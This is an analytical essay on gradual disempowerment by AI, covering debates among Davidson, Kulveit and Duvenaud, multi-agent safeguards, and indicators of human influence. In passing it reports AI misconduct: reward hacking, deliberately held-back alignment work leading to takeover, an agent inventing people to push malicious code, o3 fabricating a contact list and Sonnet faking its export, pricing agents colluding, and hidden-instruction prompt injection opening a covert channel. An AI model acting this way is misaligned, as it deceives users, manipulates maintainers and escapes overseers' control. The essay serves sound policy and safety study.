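Davidson also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks if AI doesn't seek power but doesn't quite serve people either. During the years this takes, companies could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If the systems are good enough to make progress, each generation can help align the next one better. If they deliberately hold the work back, the danger is an ordinary takeover by AI that seeks power. He did see one way that slight misalignment could last. As in today's reward hacking, the systems might do whatever earns approval, without sabotaging the research or caring whether it succeeds, and people might never find a better way to judge the results.

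His rival reading, that power ends up with a small group, could come true without a coup. Owners can let markets run while everyone else loses their wages and then their influence. Davidson agreed that this differs from a deliberate seizure of power, and he found it much more convincing than a story in which the owners lose too. This scenario is close to Drago and Laine's intelligence curse.

Agents that do what their users want would not prevent this kind of catastrophe and could make it worse. If every agent obeys its user, a person with ten million agents gets ten million times as much done as a person with one. A clerk who leaks a plan to cut disability payments is disobeying an employer, and an obedient agent in the same job wouldn't leak it.

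Greenblatt's position has the same consequence. He argued that some people would keep control if alignment worked, but thought the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring. The person he was debating suggested that power might end up with one to three people, and that a country which paid its citizens a basic income might lose ground to one that spent everything on growth. That depends on the cost of the basic income, just as it does for the two groups. A country that spent 5 per cent of its returns on a basic income would lose little influence for decades, while one that spent half would lose most of it.

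### Obedient to whom?

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the argument depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment and without power becoming concentrated. If it means that AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees with Davidson. Both meanings are in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

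To illustrate the problem, Kulveit considered AI systems that might run the US government. If they serve the government as an institution, no person gives them orders that matter, and politicians end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the systems taking over and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

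Kulveit's best example of formal power without real power is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in the rates and could spend the money. Today officials still collect it in the king's name, but he decides almost nothing. Similarly, companies could keep investing and spending in their shareholders' names long after the shareholders had stopped making the decisions.

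Another reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the American colonies broke away by force. Later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. This looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in others. The same reader thought culture offered a closer parallel. Aristocrats read writers who argued for giving power to the people, and some were sincerely persuaded. AI systems that wrote most of what people read could similarly persuade them to give up power.

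The dispute over capital income also depends on institutions. Kulveit pointed out that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A defender of his paper added that people who lose their savings today can still earn a wage, but people who live entirely on investments may starve if they lose them. The defender also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so they missed the biggest gains. Davidson answered that this would enrich the people who are allowed to invest, at the expense of everyone else and AI. If so, the example supports Davidson's reading better than Kulveit's.

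*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses small experiments to study how an assistant that serves one user affects a bystander who shares the same space. A manager's scheduling assistant, for example, might keep reserving the scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't plan its own work. In the experiments, how much influence bystanders lost varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout of the space stayed the same. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An assistant aligned with its user can therefore still harm other people, but a designer can reduce that harm by choosing a better objective. The user still gains in these cases, so the results don't show how everyone could lose.

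Making AI less obedient creates a different problem. Assistants that flatter users and confirm their existing beliefs might speed up people's loss of influence, so work on reducing flattery could count as protection against gradual disempowerment, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). But people worried about the same risk might also object to letting AI systems and their developers override users' beliefs, because that could concentrate power in the developers. A safeguard against the outcome Kulveit describes could therefore make the one Davidson describes more likely.

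### Does agreement get easier as everyone gets smarter?

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems for us, though he isn't certain. He says his view depends on whether these problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an extremely capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they can't take back. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated agreement to share power because it feared a trap it couldn't see.

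His other example is a troop of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. The representatives see developers closing in but can't always take part in the city's business as freely as other people, and they become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid more and more for the land, and the government taxes it. The representatives stay loyal throughout, but eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

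The example depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that much of the city belongs to people who don't represent monkeys, whereas Davidson expects people to own the machines. The second is that the monkeys' income grows more slowly than the rent. The table of the two groups shows that this would take either a high cost or a very long time.

Existing experiments give mixed evidence on Duvenaud's question. Communication helped the agents that shared a lake in GovSim, but the pricing agents solved their collective action problem by avoiding price wars at their customers' expense. Better bargaining among AI agents could therefore help or hurt people, depending on whether anyone in the negotiations represents the people a deal would harm.

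Even a smart adviser can't make people listen. Davidson had relied on truthful AI to warn leaders in time, but Duvenaud answered that political leaders already choose bad advisers and follow them. Another of Kulveit's supporters thought some leaders would hear the warning and accept the outcome anyway, because they might be content to stay rich and powerful for a century and let their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up.

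Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view, imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In his scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side. Companies stop selling assistants that tell hard truths because these make the companies look bad, and eventually the companies' own owners and staff don't have such assistants either. People adopt beliefs that make handing over control seem reasonable. Rival countries can't agree to slow down, because one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code to trust it, and neither country will allow this.

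He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't think the risk was large. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and he thought it might then be truthful elsewhere too. He also doubted that culture would change so much, since radical shifts often happen when an older generation dies, and in his scenario people live on. One reply was that old people usually lose their influence long before they die, once they no longer work and have little part in producing culture, and the paper expects nearly everyone to end up in that position.

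### The missing steps

Ozzie Gooen complained that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Christiano's *What failure looks like* were hand-wavy and never set out the steps from many strong AI systems to a loss of human control. He thought AI might manage a complicated world better than people do, and he expected things to go well if AI had sound judgement and people could control it. He added that inequality could rise without humanity as a whole losing control. If there was a critical gap, he wanted someone to name it and turn it into a test, such as how well the AI service that most people use does on a wisdom exam.

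One participant suggested two such gaps. Developers might train AI to follow the law and otherwise do as it likes. Or people might tell an obedient AI to run a company according to its charter, which in practice means making as much money as possible. Gooen expected AI forecasts to show the likely result of an order like that before anyone gave it. Someone else answered that a few careless people might ignore the forecast. Gooen thought that if a few careless people could cause a catastrophe, the world would look so dangerous that others would act first.

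*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related complaint from sociology. It borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People act when they invent something and again when they adopt it, but gradual scenarios tend to treat adoption as automatic. In Critch's story, people walk through the door when the board gives the order to manage without check-ins, and his argument depends on nearly every board giving that order.

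It is also unclear what people would be losing. GideonF (2025) claims in the title of a post, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, that people could lose power for good even if they could still switch AI off. David Manheim objected that such claims leave the word "control" undefined. Even today, a majority of a country's citizens can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, because laws and procedures protect the company. Another participant replied that a large majority could do it by electing people who would change the law, provided they cared enough. Researchers could get the sort of measure Gooen wanted by recording how often policies with strong public support become law, how long it takes, and whether either figure changes as AI spreads.

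### What each side would have to show

| Claim | What its supporters would have to show | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient agents are enough to prevent a permanent loss of control | Looking after people costs little, and aligned agents reach deals that last and include everyone affected | Plausible if owners can trust AI without constant checks, which nobody can do yet |
| Everyone could lose control, including the owners of obedient AI | A specific decision, or series of decisions, by which owners lose control of AI that serves them, and a reason why they can't reverse it | Kulveit and Duvenaud offer analogies, and nobody has worked out a full case |
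| Obedient AI leaves most people powerless and a few in charge | Owners can do without everyone else, and taxes, votes and wider ownership fail to stop them | The incentives are well documented, but the political outcome is open |

The middle claim is the weakest. Its defenders can explain why an owner might accept less control, but have more trouble explaining why an owner with a loyal and truthful adviser could never take control back. The third claim needs the fewest new assumptions, because societies have often left most people powerless without any AI. By itself, it also answers the question for anyone who doesn't expect to own much of the AI economy. An agent that does what its user wants protects that user, but most people's influence would depend on agents that belong to someone else.

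Researchers could already test Duvenaud's question on a small scale. They could put several generations of models into the same simulated arms race or shared fishing lake and give them ways to check one another's promises. They could then measure whether newer models reach better agreements, and whether those agreements protect people who have no agent of their own.

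## What would lower the risk, and could a gradual failure be caught in time?

A slow failure gives people years to notice it and respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of influence until later. He expects that researchers would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and that they would have more powerful AI to help them. If everyone stood to lose, everyone would also want a solution. He thinks work on AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups is urgent because resistance may fail by the time either is apparent.

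Kulveit argues in a 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that people keep leaving the problem for someone else to solve. An economist might say that governments will share out the income from AI, a political scientist that voters will keep governments honest, and a media scholar that people with money will decide what culture they get. Each answer relies on a part of society that somebody else is supposed to protect. Leaving the problem to future AI can be another way of doing this.

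Waiting makes it easier to pick the right remedy but can also make the remedy more expensive. Suppose a remedy that works is worth 10 to society. The other figures are also invented:

| When people act | Chance of choosing a remedy that works | Cost | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| In 5 years | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| In 10 years | 80% | 9 | −1 |

Waiting helps here only if the wait is short. Davidson's argument assumes that acting later gets harder only slowly and that understanding keeps improving, and there are reasons to doubt both. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that businesses will eventually redesign factories and offices around AI, and that involving people will then slow the work down and introduce errors. By then, putting people back would mean rebuilding the business. Arguing against his own view, Davidson raises the possibility that developers will do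 less and less research into what people are losing, because the findings make them look bad.

The best answer probably depends on the remedy. Records of what agents do and measurements of human influence cost little now and would help in almost any version of the problem. A heavy tax on AI or a ban on automating some profession costs a lot, and its design depends on which part of society is drifting, so Davidson's advice suits these remedies better. One participant in the discussion of his post called the gradual account "indefinite pessimism", because it gives a reason to expect trouble without specifying what form the trouble would take.

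There also seems to be time to prepare for some of the problems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes what companies reported in mid-2026. Many organisations had several agents, but few deliberately connected them, and customer-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. The framework warns that shared safeguards are cheaper to build at this stage and could become impossible to add once large populations of agents depend on one another.

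### Controls between agents

Who can install a safeguard depends on who governs the agents. A hospital that runs all its agents can change any of them. A marketplace can set rules for the sellers' agents that trade on it, but each seller controls its own. On the open internet, a shopping agent may deal with an unknown seller's agent, and nobody has authority over both.

| Control | How it helps | Main cost or gap |
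|---|---|---|
| Identity: a lasting ID that ties each agent to a responsible person or firm | One actor can't easily pose as hundreds | Nobody issues IDs that everyone trusts, and cancelling one is difficult |
| Signed logs: each firm keeps a record that it can't quietly alter later | Investigators can reconstruct events across several firms | A signature shows that a firm stands by its record, which may still be false |
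| Delays between a decision and its effect | People have time to step in | Useful deals slow down too |
| Circuit breakers: automatic pauses when activity passes a limit | A runaway process stops before anyone finds the cause | False alarms interrupt honest business |
| Varied models | Fewer agents make the same mistake together | Several systems cost more to maintain, and models from different companies still share many errors |
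| Partial insulation from the outside world | A failure is more likely to stay where it started | The agents become less useful |

Some evidence already supports the use of IDs. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. On a site like that, a hundred good reviews may come from one seller. In AISI's test, an agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. IDs would make such tricks harder, but only among participants who agree to use them.

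Logs may not identify a culprit, because some harms come from many reasonable actions with no decisive step. They help more when an error has a clear origin. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

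The agents ran on different models, but this did not prevent the failure. A label showing who had made the file, and from what source, might have prevented it. This is one anecdote from a public experiment, and most evidence for the other controls is similarly limited. The framework offers the controls as options for an organisation to weigh.

Whether a delay on transfers is fixed or random matters as much as its length. Suppose a million assistants each try to move £1,000 out of a bank on the same afternoon. If every transfer has to wait one day, the bank gets a day's warning and then loses £1 billion at once. If each transfer instead waits a random number of working days, up to 20, the bank loses about £50 million a day and has time to raise money or reassure its customers. The drawback is that savers with a good reason to leave quickly have to wait too.

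Circuit breakers work best inside one platform, as the 2010 trading pause did. The operator has to keep the exact limits secret, or agents could learn to stay just below them. If a failure has already spread to several marketplaces and their tool providers, no operator can halt all of it. An operator's legal protection is also unclear if it stops other people's business to contain a failure.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a more thorough form of insulation, in which agents would trade in a market cut off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. But such a market is valuable only if it affects the real world, and any channel that lets benefits out can also let harm out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which develops the idea of these markets, accepts that a completely sealed one "would be useless". It suggests that partly sealed markets, together with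 regulation, might limit how far a crisis spreads.

Isolation can fail even when it is deliberate. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they found one another through a shared software store. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat channel and answer an outside attacker's messages through it. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends trying several market designs on narrow, well-defined tasks before anyone relies on one. An insulated market also wouldn't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI, since the company is outside the market and wants the change.

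### Agreements between firms and states

Some safeguards, such as monitoring that stops pricing agents from colluding, reduce the profits of the firms that would have to install them. A marketplace therefore has to require this monitoring from every seller. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace also look for suspicious patterns across all sellers, such as prices that rise together, and suspend the agents involved.

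Automatic suspension could punish many honest sellers. Suppose agents collude in 50 of a platform's 1,000 product markets. A monitor flags 80 per cent of those markets, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, perhaps because a supplier raised everyone's costs on the same day. It then flags 40 markets with collusion and 95 without, so about 70 per cent of its flags are false. A flag is a good reason to investigate, but suspending agents on that evidence alone would do a lot of damage.

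Pierucci and colleagues propose a more general system in *Institutional AI*. Its central part, a *governance graph*, specifies who may do what, what overseers can observe, which actions are penalized, and how overseers record and review evidence. The system applies these rules while the agents are running, so it does not rely on training alone to make them behave. It is meant to make obeying the rules the best choice for each agent, as the fine does for the two freight firms.

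The companion paper on simulated sellers applies the graph in a market where the researchers write the rules and can see every move. Even a clear success there would be weak evidence that it would work for rivals that hide their records, or for countries that accept no common authority. Someone also has to run the system, and a firm that writes the rules for its competitors' agents would have great power over them.

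Davidson guesses that the few companies and states that lead in AI could cooperate without much difficulty. One participant in the discussion replied that they would then dispute how to divide the gains, because no split is obviously correct. For example, if a treaty would save two countries $100 billion in total, the leader might want $80 billion because it is giving up an advantage, while the other insists on half. If neither compromises, the treaty fails, even though any split between those positions would leave both better off.

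Davidson also considered a harder obstacle to his own argument, which is that a truly binding promise might require both countries to let AI enforce it with military force. Few governments would accept that. More modest agreements need less trust. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms in a shared market report incidents to one another and test their agents together in a safe environment. States could try the same with systems that neither side considers secret, such as agents that handle trade or air traffic. That would not end an arms race, but it would give officials practice at sharing bad news before a crisis.

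### Keeping people's influence

Market pressure may not protect people from a slow loss of control. Reid and colleagues point out that companies' risk assessments barely account for harms such as the loss of dignity at work, so firms have little reason to prevent them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies for society as a whole. Governments could tax AI revenue, require human oversight, limit what AI may own, make democratic processes faster and more representative, and require that laws and official decisions remain understandable to people. AI delegates could argue for the interests of individual citizens. Most of these remedies need a government that still listens to its citizens. Duvenaud's doubt about loyal representatives also applies to the AI delegates.

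Davidson sketches a way to make people's income depend less on whichever government is in power. The state would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A later parliament could cancel next year's welfare payments with a single vote, but it would have to confiscate people's property to take away their investment income.

If each adult received £200,000 and earned 5 per cent a year on it, they would have an income of £10,000. Grants for 50 million adults would cost £10 trillion, so a country would need to become much richer before it could pay for them all at once. If the economy also grew by 5 per cent a year, it would be 11.5 times as large after 50 years, but the fund of someone who spent all the returns would be the same size. That person's share of the country's capital would have fallen by 91 per cent.

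An owner who spends half of the returns and reinvests the rest keeps about 30 per cent of the original share. The grant could therefore prevent destitution while leaving people with less and less influence. Raising the grant over time would help, but the government would have to decide on it every year, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and the state would only make one another worse. They start in fairly good condition, so they might equally keep one another that way. People with a secure income can pay for newspapers and political parties, which can then defend that income. The direction of this feedback is partly an empirical question, so it is worth measuring.

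### Which readings would be a warning?

Several possible indicators of human influence already exist or would be easy to create. The warnings in the table are suggestions that nobody has tested against a real case, because no society has lost control to AI.

| Indicator | Does anyone measure it? | A worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Yes, in national accounts | It falls for several years, and fastest in the industries that use the most AI |
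| Share of government revenue from AI companies | No regular series, though tax records could supply one | It approaches the 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil |
| Share of AI output that a person reviews | Only in single studies, such as He and colleagues' software company | It keeps falling while reviewers also catch fewer planted faults |
| How often popular policies become law | Researchers have measured it in some countries | It falls most on issues that matter to AI companies |
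| Time an organisation could operate without its AI | Rarely, if at all | It is shorter than the time needed to replace the system |

Planted faults make the third indicator much more useful. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in work that people check, then comparing how many they catch under normal pressure and with plenty of time. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted faults with enough time and 30 of 50 on an ordinary day. Workload is then causing them to miss 15 faults they would otherwise catch.

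With only 50 faults, the ordinary result of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test can reveal a large gap but not a small decline from one month to the next. It also covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. An organisation could still run it every quarter at low cost, and a regulator could ask hospitals or banks to report the results.

Kulveit and colleagues want measurements that go further, such as how many major company decisions AI makes and how much of the culture people consume comes from AI. These are harder to define. For example, a manager who accepts an AI recommendation after an hour's thought would look the same in most records as one who accepts it in ten seconds. Duvenaud has mentioned an early project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing.

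A single index would be easy to report, but it could hide a collapse in one area behind an improvement in another. It could also become a target, like the city's figure for reported crime. Publishing the measurements separately, and keeping some of them independent of the government being measured, would lower these risks.

Some changes in infrastructure may appear before any change in wages or voting. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research on the tools that agents connect to online, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. This shows how quickly AI can come to supply the tools that other AI depends on, a change that a yearly labour survey would miss. It doesn't show that people have lost control, since they may have ordered and checked the tools.

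### What do current rules cover?

Most existing guidance assigns duties to individual developers or organisations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, asks the companies behind the most powerful models to assess severe risks, and lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider. But a developer can examine only what it has access to, and the code does not make anyone responsible for testing a whole market in which several companies' agents interact.

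Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations that use agents. Reid and colleagues list it among guidance for governing single agents, but they also draw on it for controls that span several agents. These include tagging data with its origin as it passes between agents, so that investigators can trace a compromise, and mapping what data crosses from one organisation to another. Their list of single-agent guidance also includes *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which Australia's signals intelligence agency published with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

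The Australian framework covers interactions in the most detail, but it is not binding, makes no policy recommendations, and puts gradual disempowerment outside its scope. Its main use for policymakers is to show which problems nobody is responsible for. Nobody has the authority to issue and cancel agent IDs everywhere, or to halt a failure that has spread across several platforms, and nobody collects the small failures that companies keep to themselves. Victims may also have nobody to sue when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm.

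Even if governments closed these gaps, the rules would still mostly concern whether agents work safely together. They would not require anyone to track how many firms in an industry stopped using human reviewers in the same year, or whether those firms could reverse the decision. Labour ministries, tax authorities and election researchers are better placed than an AI safety regulator to collect this information, but somebody would have to ask them to combine what they know.

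### When it is better to delegate

Many of these remedies keep people involved in decisions, and Davidson thinks that could be a serious mistake because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI were reliably aligned, he expects that handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen. He compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and he criticises the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaning towards keeping people involved even after strong evidence that AI is aligned.

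A hypothetical hospital shows how serious the objection can be. AI reads its 10,000 scans a year and gets 1 per cent wrong. Doctors who stay in practice get 4 per cent wrong, and doctors who have lost the skill get 20 per cent wrong. The hospital reserves 1,000 scans a year to keep its doctors in practice, which causes 30 extra errors a year. If the AI were unavailable for a month, the doctors would have to read about 833 scans, and their practice would prevent about 133 errors. The policy therefore reduces total errors only if such a month happens more often than about once every four or five years.

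The hospital has better options. Doctors could practise on old scans whose results it already knows, which takes their time but harms no patients. They could also recheck a small random sample of the AI's work, so that the hospital would notice if the AI got worse. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that automatic rules handle minor actions that are easy to undo, while people review serious, unusual or irreversible ones.

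Davidson's argument is strongest for decisions with a right answer that somebody can eventually check, such as reading a scan, and weaker where people disagree about the goal. A clerk who refuses to send letters cutting disability payments may be making no factual error, so more accurate software would not replace that refusal. Davidson's argument also leaves Kulveit's question unanswered, because a system can reliably serve a government without serving the people it governs.

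Delegating decisions to AI is safer if the people affected can take them back, and the only good way to find out whether they can is to practice. A tax office could let AI process every return while parliament keeps control of the rates. Once a year, one branch could do a week's work with the AI switched off and publish how long it took.
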